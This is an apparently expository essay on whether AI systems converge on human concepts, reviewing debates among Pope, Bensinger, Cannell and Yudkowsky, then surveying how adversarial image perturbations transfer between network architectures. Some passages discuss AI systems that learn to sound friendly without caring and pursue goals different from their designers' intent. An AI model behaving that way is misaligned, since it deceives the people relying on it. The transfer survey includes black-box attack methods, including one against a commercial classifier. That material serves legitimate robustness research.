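Pope's proposed mechanism for convergence is that workable minds lie on a thin manifold. A critic replied that humans could still occupy a small part of a space with few dimensions. Suppose minds vary along 40 dimensions and people differ along only three. Even if people covered half of the possible range on each of the other 37, they would occupy one part in $2^{37}$ of the space, or about one in 137 billion. This figure again assumes that every part of the space is equally likely. Pope answered that data matters much more than architecture in deciding where a mind ends up, so training on human data can bring an AI surprisingly close to us. He also granted that "huge gaps" remain between a language model's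 training data and what human brains learn to do.

In the comments under Bensinger's essay, Pope also objected that any training process can be described as random sampling from some distribution, so the description is uninformative until someone explains how that distribution differs from the one behind human learning. One commenter asked whether the fact that they differ was enough. Pope replied that people's inductive biases also differ, without making people alien to each other. Another commenter suggested that Bensinger argue instead that human plans have unusual features that come from human biology and culture, both of which artificial networks lack. This version doesn't rely on counting possible plans, but its defenders would have to explain what biology and culture contribute.

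### Different conditions

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals have a body to keep alive, they compete and cooperate with others of their kind, and a serious failure at almost any task can kill them. Natural selection therefore gave them fear, anger, curiosity and a fairly even spread of abilities. A language model first learns to imitate human text, then learns to collect rewards on set tasks, and then companies select the versions that users like best. A model can fail at a task such as counting the letters in "strawberry" without dying, and Karpathy thinks this is why its abilities are so uneven. He also lists differences in hardware, learning rule and memory, but considers the difference in pressures more important.

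Humans and machines also have different physical limits. Bensinger points out that people can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of complex mathematical structures in working memory at once. Because people have so little working memory, they have to group things, round them off and write them down. A machine that can hold every detail in memory has less need for the concepts people use to simplify a problem.

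The amount of experience also differs. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day for eighty years would take in fewer than a billion words, while a large language model trains on trillions of tokens. Even Cannell, who thinks language models are very human, compares GPT-4 to a human cortex that has trained for perhaps ten thousand years.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, add an argument based on the size of the human genome in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The genome has about 3 billion DNA bases at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Natural selection could shape the brain only through this limited amount of information. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but the genome had no room for complete instructions on when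 to fake friendship. Making people who really cared about their friends was a simpler way to get the same result. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so it can store an enormous number of ways to sound friendly and has much less need for the simpler solution of actually caring.

Cannell's case for the brain as a general learner also starts from the genome's small size. The two arguments are compatible because they are about different parts of the mind. If the genome is small, knowledge has to come from learning, but the genome can still specify a reward system, as Cannell accepts. Bensinger puts more weight on what is innate. He thinks the important differences lie in complicated machinery in the human brain, and that raising an AI like a child wouldn't reproduce it.

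Yudkowsky and Soares also point to how a language model computes. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 126 layers of about four steps each, so it performs at most around 500 steps in sequence for each new token, though it does billions of calculations in parallel. Their "wild guess" is that such a model is mostly a huge collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns that work well together. The argument was already weak evidence about future systems when they published it. Reasoning models get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that the newest models seemed less shallow.

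These differences are better evidence about what an AI will want than about what it will know. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. In MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that factual questions about the world have close to a single set of answers, and that training pushes a system towards those answers by correcting its wrong predictions. He also thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is close to premise 1 of the convergence argument. But he sees no similar correction for goals, because a system can do well in training while wanting something quite different from what its designers intended.

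This concession is compatible with his claim that AI thought is alien, but it makes the claim harder to support. Two minds can both have accurate beliefs without sharing concepts. For example, one person can find their way around a city by landmarks and another by map coordinates, and they can still agree about where everything is. But accuracy limits how strange their concepts can be, because both sets of concepts have to fit the same streets.

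### Predicting people without resembling them

The best reason to expect humanlike AI, on the convergence view, is that language models learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in another part of their supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to know them as individuals and may become very good at acting drunk, but she doesn't get drunk. If she did, she might confuse one drunk with another, and her predictions would get worse. Anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore learn to keep her sober.

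People often predict what an angry friend will do by letting themselves feel a little angry. This works because both brains have the same basic design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a language model starts out with nothing in common with the people it predicts, so it can't use this shortcut. They add that reasoning well under uncertainty usually means keeping several possibilities in mind instead of acting out one of them. Bensinger similarly argues that a system can model clouds well without being a cloud. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that words record only the surface of human thought, so a model can't learn the rest by imitating it directly.

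Pope thinks language models use some of the same machinery to represent themselves and others. A transformer passes information between the tokens of a text, so the emotion a model attributes to a character can "smear" into its own decisions about that character. But he called the effect very weak and reported that it was much harder to get his example to work on one later model, and that it didn't work on GPT-4 at all. If that pattern is general, it fits the actress story, in which better training reduces this leakage.

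The analogy supports a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares draw from it. The actress stays sober, but to predict the drunks she has to understand what a round of drinks is, what counts as an insult and who owes whom money. Her concepts match theirs very closely. A good model of clouds isn't wet, but it includes temperature and moisture. So a system that predicts people well may have concepts much like theirs without feeling what they feel or wanting what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to doubt that imitation produces human feelings, but those reasons are much weaker evidence against shared concepts.

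### The perfect predictor

Cannell defended the opposite view in the comments under Bensinger's essay. He wrote that language models and brains learn from basically the same data, have similar objectives and approximate the same ideal way of updating beliefs, so they learn very similar internal models. A critic answered that this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to AIXI.

AIXI is a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It predicts by Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. The total weight of a sequence $x$ is

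$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4 again, and suppose that only two programs fit it, a 10-bit one that continues with 8 and a 12-bit one that continues with 7. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the predictor gives a probability of 4/5 to the next number being 8 and 1/5 to its being 7. No real computer can run the full method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output.

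If this predictor received everything a person sees and hears, it would meet all of Cannell's conditions, because it would have the same data, predict what comes next, and follow the ideal way of updating beliefs exactly. But its internal models would be programs that simulate whole worlds, including every human brain in them, and no person thinks that way. The critic concluded that similar data and objectives can't establish that two systems have similar internal models, and that finding out requires looking inside the systems and comparing their concepts.

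Cannell replied that such a predictor would be very human in one sense, since it would contain actual human minds. Sampling text from it would amount to reading what people wrote in universes close to ours. The critic accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because people don't predict each other by running exact copies of each other's brains, and the part of a system that makes its plans doesn't have to be the part that contains a human.

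Cannell then argued, more convincingly, that brains and artificial networks converge partly because physics allows only a narrow set of efficient solutions, and partly because language models are distillations of human thought. AIXI doesn't have to be efficient, so it isn't a counterexample to this version, though it still rules out the simpler argument from data and objectives alone. The improved argument depends on real brains and computers facing limits similar enough to push them towards the same solutions, and their differences in memory, experience and hardware are reasons to doubt that they do.

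The two sides also disagreed about how far learning from human data can make up for a different origin. One commenter expected aliens able to build an industrial civilisation to be more like us than language models are. Cannell expected language models to be more like us, because they learn from human thought. Asked about alien children raised on Earth, he said they would mostly turn out as earthlings in alien bodies, provided that their brains were about the same size as ours and had evolved along a roughly parallel path. That condition implies that the result depends partly on the brain as well as on the data.

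Cannell never claimed that an AI with a humanlike mind would be safe. Two AIXI agents with exactly the same model of the world but different rewards might end up killing each other, and people who think alike still fight. He does think that a model trained on human writing can pick up some human values from it, which he considers more hopeful than starting from nothing. He and Yudkowsky both think that an AI can understand the world correctly and still want the wrong things, so they are closer on goals than their descriptions of AI as "extremely human" and "utterly alien" suggest.

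### Convergence that depends on conditions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026, takes a middle position based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. But this shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same seas without one, look quite different.

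The essay applies this to abstractions, concepts that leave out detail. An exact physical description of an apple would need about $10^{25}$ numbers, but its position and momentum are usually enough to predict where it will land when thrown. Computation uses resources in every physical system, so the essay predicts that very different learners will arrive at arithmetic and at concepts such as "object". Other concepts are shared only by learners that have more in common. Visitors from another planet would probably have a concept of liquids if they lived at roughly our scale, but they would learn about chairs and promises only by studying us.

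The author's main example is image classifiers. Adversarial examples suggest that an ordinary classifier's concept of an apple only partly overlaps with ours. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers across them. Successful attacks on these classifiers changed images in ways that people could understand. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. The author concludes that a network can learn humanlike visual concepts, but only if its design includes some constraint of this kind.

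The analogy can explain why networks often agree with people and why the agreement can suddenly break down, a pattern that is hard to explain on the other two views. But if researchers can attribute every match to shared pressures and every mismatch to some missing condition, no result would count against the hypothesis. To avoid this, its supporters would have to name the conditions in advance, as a biologist could predict that a fast marine animal without a spine won't look like a shark. The essay describes only one such condition in detail, and only for vision.

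Several commenters also found it hard to separate the idea from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the most useful concepts are features of the world and that many kinds of mind will therefore find them. One of them argued that concepts that arise only from the pressures to predict well and save resources should be nearly universal, because those pressures are. The disagreement matters most for complicated concepts such as goodness. If a model's idea of goodness matches ours only under certain training conditions, it could seem right in every ordinary case but fail when someone relies on it heavily.

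### More reinforcement learning

Training conditions are already changing, as developers put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. xAI said in 2025 that it used as much computing power for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for the earlier training on text. Some people in the convergence debate think this shift will make models less like each other and less like humans.

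In reinforcement learning, a model learns from those of its own attempts that earn a reward, so its early choices affect what it learns from later, whereas a model learning to predict text gets the same text whatever it does. Suppose two styles of proof work equally well and a model starts by trying each half the time. If the first style comes up by chance in seven of the first ten attempts, and all ten earn a reward, training strengthens that style more. The model then uses it more often and gets more practice at it. A second run with different luck can settle on the other style. An OpenAI employee has described something similar in practice, writing that a new run on the same data gives a model a slightly different personality.

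Reinforcement learning can also produce abilities that don't come from people. Yudkowsky opens *AGI Ruin* with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Cannell's point about distillation doesn't apply to skills learned this way. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the concern that strong optimisation will find and exploit the places where a model's concepts differ from ours.

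But reinforcement learning could also make AI more like a human mind. In mathematics and programming, the rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, and Yudkowsky's own argument implies that systems corrected by reality should come to agree about it. Most current models also start reinforcement learning with what they learned from human text, and Pope counts the use of rewards as a similarity between AI and the brain. More reinforcement learning could therefore make the general way AI learns more like ours, while making the results depend more on which rewards a company chooses. Those rewards have little in common with hunger or friendship, so reinforcement learning is a better reason to expect unfamiliar goals than unfamiliar concepts. There is still little evidence that it changes concepts, since slight differences in personality between training runs don't show that two models understand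 the world differently.

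## How far adversarial examples transfer between architectures

Transfer experiments offer a test of Betker's claim that architecture hardly affects what a network learns. If a convolutional network and a transformer learned the same things from the same photographs, an image altered to mislead one of them should usually mislead the other too. Researchers measure this with a transfer rate. They take images that models A and B both classify correctly, alter them to mislead A, and count how many of the altered copies B gets wrong:

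$$t_{A\to B} = \frac{\text{altered images that } B \text{ misclassifies}}{\text{images that } A \text{ and } B \text{ both classified correctly}}$$

The transfer rate between two architectures can depend heavily on which one was used to generate the adversarial examples. Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%, and much of this spread comes from how researchers ran the test.

### Handwritten digits

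Szegedy and colleagues made their first measurements on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using simple networks without convolutions. The smallest changes that misled these networks were typically about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square), on a scale from 0 to 1. Digits altered to mislead a network with two hidden layers of 100 units also misled one with two layers of 200 units 6.6% of the time. The rate was 20.3% in the other direction.

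"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested whether transfer depends on shared training examples by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and training three networks. The first two learned from the same half but had layers of different widths. The third had the same layout as the first but learned from the other half. Adversarial examples made for the first network misled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Random noise of the same size gave them error rates of 2.6% and 2.4%.

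These rates are low partly because the smallest change that fools the source network only just moves an image across that network's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may be slightly further away. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused fewer than 3% errors. The same two networks can therefore look almost unrelated or fairly similar, depending on the size of the change. At both sizes, using different training images reduced transfer more than changing the layer widths did.

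Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to methods other than neural networks, again on MNIST. Logistic regression adds up weighted pixel values, much like the toy panda classifier, while a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels. With a budget of 0.25, examples made for a logistic regression model misled a decision tree 87.42% of the time. They misled a support vector machine, which places its boundaries as far as possible from the training examples, 91.43% of the time. The neural network was the hardest to mislead, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered digits, depending on the source model, compared with 47.20% to 89.29% for the decision tree. The comparison between source models was uneven, because the attack on the decision tree made changes only about a tenth as large as most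 of the others.

Decision trees and logistic regression models differ greatly in design and in how they learn. If adversarial examples often transfer between them, transfer doesn't require two systems to be deeply alike. When the task is only to tell ten digits apart, a few simple pixel patterns may mislead both.

### Photographs

Results on digits might not hold for large networks, so Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five convolutional ImageNet classifiers: three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and changed them by a root mean square of about 23 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. For each pair of models, between 61% and 95% of the images made for one misled the other. Sharing a design made little difference, since examples made for VGG-16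 misled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for either of the larger ResNets did.

These were large changes. The later ImageNet studies described below limited each pixel's change to 8 or 16 levels, which also caps the root mean square change at that number. When Liu and colleagues kept the root mean square change below 2, the source model still misclassified the images, but they didn't transfer well to other models.

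*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks, the largest comparison at the time. The researchers said that one finding could help an outsider identify a hidden model's architecture. That would be possible only if architecture affects a network's behaviour in recognisable ways.

Targeted transfer was much rarer. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made with existing methods almost never kept their target label on a second model. *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (2018) used each of several attacks to make 1,000 images for Inception V3, another convolutional network, and tested them on AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. Most of the targeted attacks transferred less than 0.5% of the time. A model that always chose a wrong label at random would pick the attacker's label about 0.1% of the time,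 so these rates are not far above chance.

But a low transfer rate may only mean that the attack relied on quirks of the source model. Liu and colleagues also made images that misled several models at once, and a large proportion of these transferred with their target labels. Some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, even though the researchers didn't know its model or training data and its categories were quite different from ImageNet's. So some changes make different networks classify an image as the same wrong object, though an attack on a single network rarely finds them.

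### Convolutional networks and transformers

The large networks in these studies were convolutional, so they shared some inductive bias. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, allowed a much harder test. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compares transformers (ViT) with conventional ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT). BiT models are convolutional networks that, like the transformers in the study, were first trained on a much larger collection of photographs. For each pair of models, the researchers tried three attacks on 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, and kept the highest transfer rate. The budgets of 0.031 and 0.062 equal about 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255.

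| Source | Target | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | ImageNet, ε = 0.062 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Smaller ResNet | Larger ResNet | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | Smaller ResNet | 13.0% | 43.7% |
| Smaller ResNet | ViT-L-16 | 5.3% | 18.8% |
| ViT-L-16 | BiT-50 | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| BiT-50 | ViT-L-16 | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| BiT-50 | Smaller ResNet | 7.0% | 24.7% |

The smaller and larger ResNets have 56 and 164 layers on CIFAR-10, and 50 and 152 on ImageNet.

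Mahmood and colleagues concluded that transfer is generally high within a family of models and low between families, though they described this as a trend with exceptions. On ImageNet, for example, adversarial examples made for one of the two BiT models fooled the other only 24.9% or 28.0% of the time, depending on the direction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), which used the one-step attack at several budgets, also found that examples transfer well between models of similar structure. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) confirmed that transfer between families is low and found that transfer within a family falls as the models get larger.

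All three studies found that examples made for transformers mislead convolutional networks more often than the reverse. If transfer measured only how much two models had learned in common, the direction wouldn't matter. One suggested reason for the difference is that transformers rely less on fine local detail, which attacks on convolutional networks tend to alter.

Low transfer between families could also result from the attacks used, since researchers developed most of them on convolutional networks. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) found only moderate transfer from transformers to convolutional networks with conventional attacks, and more with an attack suited to transformers. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) made ImageNet examples for four transformers, changing each pixel value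 by at most 16 levels, and tested them on four convolutional networks. An ordinary many-step attack succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. Their own attack, which avoided tuning the changes to the source's attention layers, succeeded 42.6% of the time. The ordinary attack succeeded only 26.2% of the time between transformers, so the choice of attack mattered more here than whether the target was in the same family.

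Wei and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of network are "not as different as one might suspect", but their experiment only partly supports this. The better attack also raised transfer between transformers, to 58.7%, so a gap between the two kinds remained. They tested only the easier direction, with transformers as sources.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested transfer in both directions between a transformer and a convolutional network, on ImageNet and with the same budget. From the transformer ViT-B/16 to the convolutional ResNet-50, a combination of improved attacks raised the success rate from 10.2% to 51.1%. From ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, none of nine attacks exceeded 13.4%. So far as these attacks can show, adversarial examples transfer much better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction.

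### A similarity score for 69 architectures

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how similar 69 networks were by how well adversarial examples transferred between them. They chose networks trained on ImageNet without extra data that classified between 79% and 83% of its test photographs correctly, so large differences in training data or accuracy can't explain the results.

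For two models A and B, let $X$ be the set of images that both classify correctly. The researchers altered each image $x$ in $X$ twice, with a many-step attack and a budget of 8/255. One copy, $x_A$, was meant to mislead A, and the other, $x_B$, was meant to mislead B. They then tested each copy on the other model and calculated

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}\right].$$

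Here $y$ is the correct label, and each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model gets the image wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The scaled sum is the average of the two transfer rates in per cent. The tiny number $\varepsilon_s$ is there only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If 20% of the examples made for B mislead A and 10% of those made for A mislead B, the average is 15% and the score is $\log 15$, or about 2.7. The highest possible score is $\log 100$, about 4.6. Averaging gives each pair of models a single score but hides the difference between the two directions.

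The average score over all 69 networks was 2.73, or a transfer rate of about 15%. Copies of one architecture that differed only in their random starting weights scored 4.23 for ResNet-50 and 4.21 for the transformer ViT-S, or about 68%. Changing settings such as the learning rate made only slightly more difference. Broader changes in training, such as a different kind of supervision or different ways of distorting the training images, lowered the score to 3.27 for ResNet-50 and 3.44 for ViT-S, which is still well above the average between architectures.

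To find out which design choices separate networks most, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 features and trained a statistical model to predict the score from the features on which two networks differed. The most important feature was the network's basic type: convolutional network, transformer or MLP-Mixer (a design that uses neither convolutions nor attention). The stem, the first layer that processes the image, mattered about as much as whether a network contained attention layers. Convolutions designed to save computation hardly mattered.

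Sorting the networks into ten groups by similarity also showed the importance of the stem. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, fell into a group made up mostly of transformers. The networks in that group all have a stem that cuts the image into small patches, four pixels on a side. The usual division into convolutional networks and transformers therefore misses some differences that affect transfer.

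These results count against Betker's view that networks trained on the same data become alike whatever their design. All 69 networks learned from the same photographs and reached nearly the same accuracy, yet an adversarial example made for one usually failed to fool another. But Betker was talking about the images that generators produce. Two networks could agree on almost every ordinary picture and still respond differently to changes designed to fool one of them.

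The similarity score is also a rough guide to how differently two networks behave on unaltered images. If two networks make different mistakes, averaging their answers should remove more errors. Hwang and colleagues found that pairs with lower similarity scores gained more from averaging, though the correlation across 2,346 pairs was only −0.32.

### Why transfer rates mislead

A single transfer rate depends on several things besides how similar the two models are.

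The measured transfer rate depends partly on the attack. With ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target, Yu and colleagues measured a rate of 49.0% for a plain many-step attack and 92.9% for the best of the nine attacks. A different attack worked best on transformers, and the ranking of some pairs of attacks reversed when the researchers changed the source or the target. In Wei and colleagues' tests from transformers to convolutional networks, an attack designed around image regions that convolutional networks share succeeded only 2.5% of the time, while their own succeeded 42.6% of the time. Someone who had tried only the weaker attack might have concluded that the two families had nothing in common. A measured rate is therefore better read as a lower limit on how often some change within the budget would mislead both models.

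Comparing pairs of models under the same attack is safer. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their score with several other attacks, and the new scores correlated highly with the original ones.

A large perturbation budget can make transfer look like stronger evidence of shared learning than it is. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), the one-step attack's average success rate rose from 49% to 90% as the budget increased across seven values, although these averages somewhat overstate transfer because they include the source model. Once a change is large enough to make a picture hard to recognise, almost any classifier will make mistakes on it, so shared mistakes are no longer evidence of shared learning. This objection applies less to targeted transfer.

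Some targets are also easy to mislead whatever the source. Yu and colleagues included spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses once their input passes a threshold. Examples made for ViT-B/16 with the plain attack misled a spiking network converted from a ResNet 57.3% of the time, but misled ViT-L/16, a larger transformer of the same type, only 36.4% of the time. ViT-B/16 surely has more in common with ViT-L/16 than with a spiking ResNet, and Yu and colleagues attribute the high rate to the fragility of spiking networks.

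Requiring an example to mislead many different models is one way to allow for weak targets. In Yu and colleagues' strictest test, an image counted only if it misled all 18 targets, and the best combination of source model and attack succeeded 5.56% of the time. They conclude that earlier work overestimated transfer because it mostly compared convolutional networks with each other.

Details that have little to do with what a network has learned, such as input resolution, can also lower the transfer rate. Mahmood and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-L-16 on ImageNet, one that takes images 224 pixels square and one that takes them 512 pixels square. Examples made for the 512-pixel version misled the 224-pixel version 43.4% of the time. Examples made for the 224-pixel version misled ResNet-50, a different architecture, at almost the same rate.

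#### Shared training data

Shared training data is the most serious complication for the convergence argument. In most of the ImageNet studies, the source and target models learned from the same photographs. They may therefore have learned the same quirks of those photographs, as the mushroom society's networks did with the green tint. High transfer would then be due to the dataset rather than to something common to learners in general.

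Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that a model's earlier training can matter more than its architecture for whether adversarial examples transfer to it. Examples made for ViT-L-16, a transformer, misled BiT-50 42.5% of the time but the smaller ResNet only 13.0%. Both targets are convolutional networks, but only BiT-50, like ViT-L-16, had first trained on a much larger set of photographs. The evidence is mixed, because examples made for BiT-50 rarely misled either the transformer or the ResNet. The two convolutional networks also differ in size and design, so the study can't isolate the effect of the training data.

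Sometimes two models are similar because one was trained to imitate the other. Papernot and colleagues misled a commercial classifier hosted by Amazon with 96.19% of their adversarial examples, which is among the highest rates in the literature. But they made those examples using a model they had trained on the Amazon classifier's answers to 800 queries. The result shows that the service was vulnerable, but not that independently trained models come to resemble each other.

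The best way to test whether transfer depends on shared training data is to train the source and the target on different examples. Papernot and colleagues trained five neural networks, each on its own 10,000 digits. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, every network's adversarial examples misled each of the others at least 49% of the time. This result and Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with the two halves of MNIST show that transfer doesn't require the same training images. But in both experiments all the images came from one collection, so a quirk of the whole collection could still have affected every network.

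### More recent models

Nearly all of these rates come from image classifiers trained on labelled photographs. They are weak evidence about models trained on images paired with text, or about state-space networks. Yu and colleagues listed image-text models among the gaps in their 2023 benchmark.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) measures transfer between models made robust by adversarial training. Examples made for one robust convolutional network reduced another's accuracy to 9.02%, and examples made for one robust transformer reduced another's to 11.95%. The study also found strong transfer between robust models with dissimilar architectures, and it attributes the effect to the way adversarial training changes a model's features. If this is right, a change in training can make convolutional networks and transformers more alike, so the low transfer between them isn't fixed by their architectures.

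It may be impossible to measure completely how much two models share. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that no practical set of tests could cover every source model and every region of altered images that might mislead a given target. They recommend testing with a mix of sources, some with internal representations similar to the target's and some without. This would also help in comparing architectures, since a low transfer rate from a single source may only mean that the researchers chose an unsuitable one.

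## Why adversarial examples transfer

Transfer supports the convergence view only if networks share mistakes because they have learned similar things. The leading explanations of transfer differ in how much similarity they require, and some require very little.

### Aligned gradients

The simplest explanation is geometric. Take two linear classifiers like the toy panda classifier, a source with the list of weights $w_s$ and a target with the list $w_t$. Suppose an attacker may move an image a straight-line distance of $\epsilon$. The change that lowers the source model's score fastest points directly against its weights, so $\delta = -\epsilon\, w_s / \|w_s\|$. The same change moves the target model's score by

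$$w_t \cdot \delta = -\epsilon\, \|w_t\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of weights. If the lists point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the target feels the full effect. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the target's score doesn't move. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, target weights of length 2 and a cosine of 0.3, the target's score falls by 0.3. An image that the target scored at 0.2 changes category, while one that it scored at 0.4 doesn't.

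Even partial alignment between two networks needs an explanation, because a cosine of 0.3 is very high for images. A colour image 32 pixels square has 3,072 inputs, and in that many dimensions two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the average size of the cosine between random directions in $H$ dimensions as about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, which is 0.014 here. A cosine of 0.3 is about 20 times that, and the paper's bound on extreme values implies that two random directions would have a cosine that large less than once in $10^{59}$ tries.

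The geometry explains some patterns in measured transfer rates. The target makes a mistake when $\epsilon\cos\theta$ is larger than the image's distance from the target's decision boundary. If the image is equally far from both models' boundaries, the attacker needs a change $1/\cos\theta$ times as large to mislead the target as to mislead the source, or 3.3 times as large when the cosine is 0.3. This is why the smallest changes that Szegedy and colleagues found rarely transferred, while slightly larger ones transferred much better.

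It also suggests why transfer can be easier in one direction than the other. Although the cosine is the same in both directions, the distances to the boundaries differ, and the model with boundaries closer to its images is easier to attack. All of this is only approximate for deep networks.

Deep networks also have many directions in which a small change to the input misleads them. Tramèr and colleagues estimated in 2017 that these directions span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that different models share a significant part of it. They also described cases in which adversarial examples don't transfer between models that perform well on the same task. Suppose the mushroom society photographer's camera had left a faint stripe on his pictures as well as the green tint. One network could learn to use only the tint and another only the stripe. Both would classify every photograph correctly,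 but removing the tint would mislead only the first.

How closely two models' gradients align also depends on how the models were trained. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) plotted the attack gradients of two ordinary classifiers on one two-dimensional map, and the gradients of both fell into the same clusters. They then trained other classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded keeping the categories mixed together in the hidden layers. These classifiers averaged 99.16% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.82% for ordinary ones, but their gradients did not line up with those of an ordinary classifier or with each other's. Maps of this kind distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than measured cosines. Still, the result suggests that two networks can learn a task equally well from the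 same data without sharing weaknesses.

Aligned gradients explain how a mistake carries over from one network to another, but not why separately trained networks have aligned gradients.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the alignment to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change that the attacker is allowed to make:

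$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the left-hand condition and fails the right-hand one.

A simplified version of a model they analyse shows why a learner would rely on such a feature. Suppose each picture yields two independent measurements. The first averages 1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons, and the second averages 0.1 for pandas and −0.1 for gibbons. The first varies a lot (a standard deviation of 1), so its sign identifies the animal correctly only 84% of the time. The second varies much less (a standard deviation of about 0.03), so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

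The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100. A typical panda scores 1 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. If an attacker lowers the smaller measurement by 0.2, the score becomes 1 − 10 = −9, and the classifier labels the picture "gibbon". Learners that get much more than 84% of these pictures right must use the smaller measurement, so the same small change will tend to cause errors in all of them.

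To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training photograph a wrong label according to a fixed rule. Every cat, for example, might become a "deer".
3. They altered each photograph very slightly, until the trained network also gave it the wrong label.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but the altered photographs and their wrong labels.
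5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, and someone who learned from it would call real cats deer. But the new network correctly classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the figure was 63.3%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%.

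The fixed rule is the stricter test. With random labels, the alterations may add a little visible information about the new label, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found that a network could gain a little accuracy from that information. Under the fixed rule, everything visible in a picture points to a wrong answer. Only the tiny alterations connect the pictures to the right categories, so they must contain patterns that predict the category in ordinary photographs.

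If the patterns are in the data, separate networks will tend to find the same ones, and an attack that reverses a pattern will mislead every network that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled photographs they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these photographs were also misled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as we would expect if they shared patterns with it. But some other similarity to ResNet-50 might also explain both results, and five architectures are too few to rule that out.

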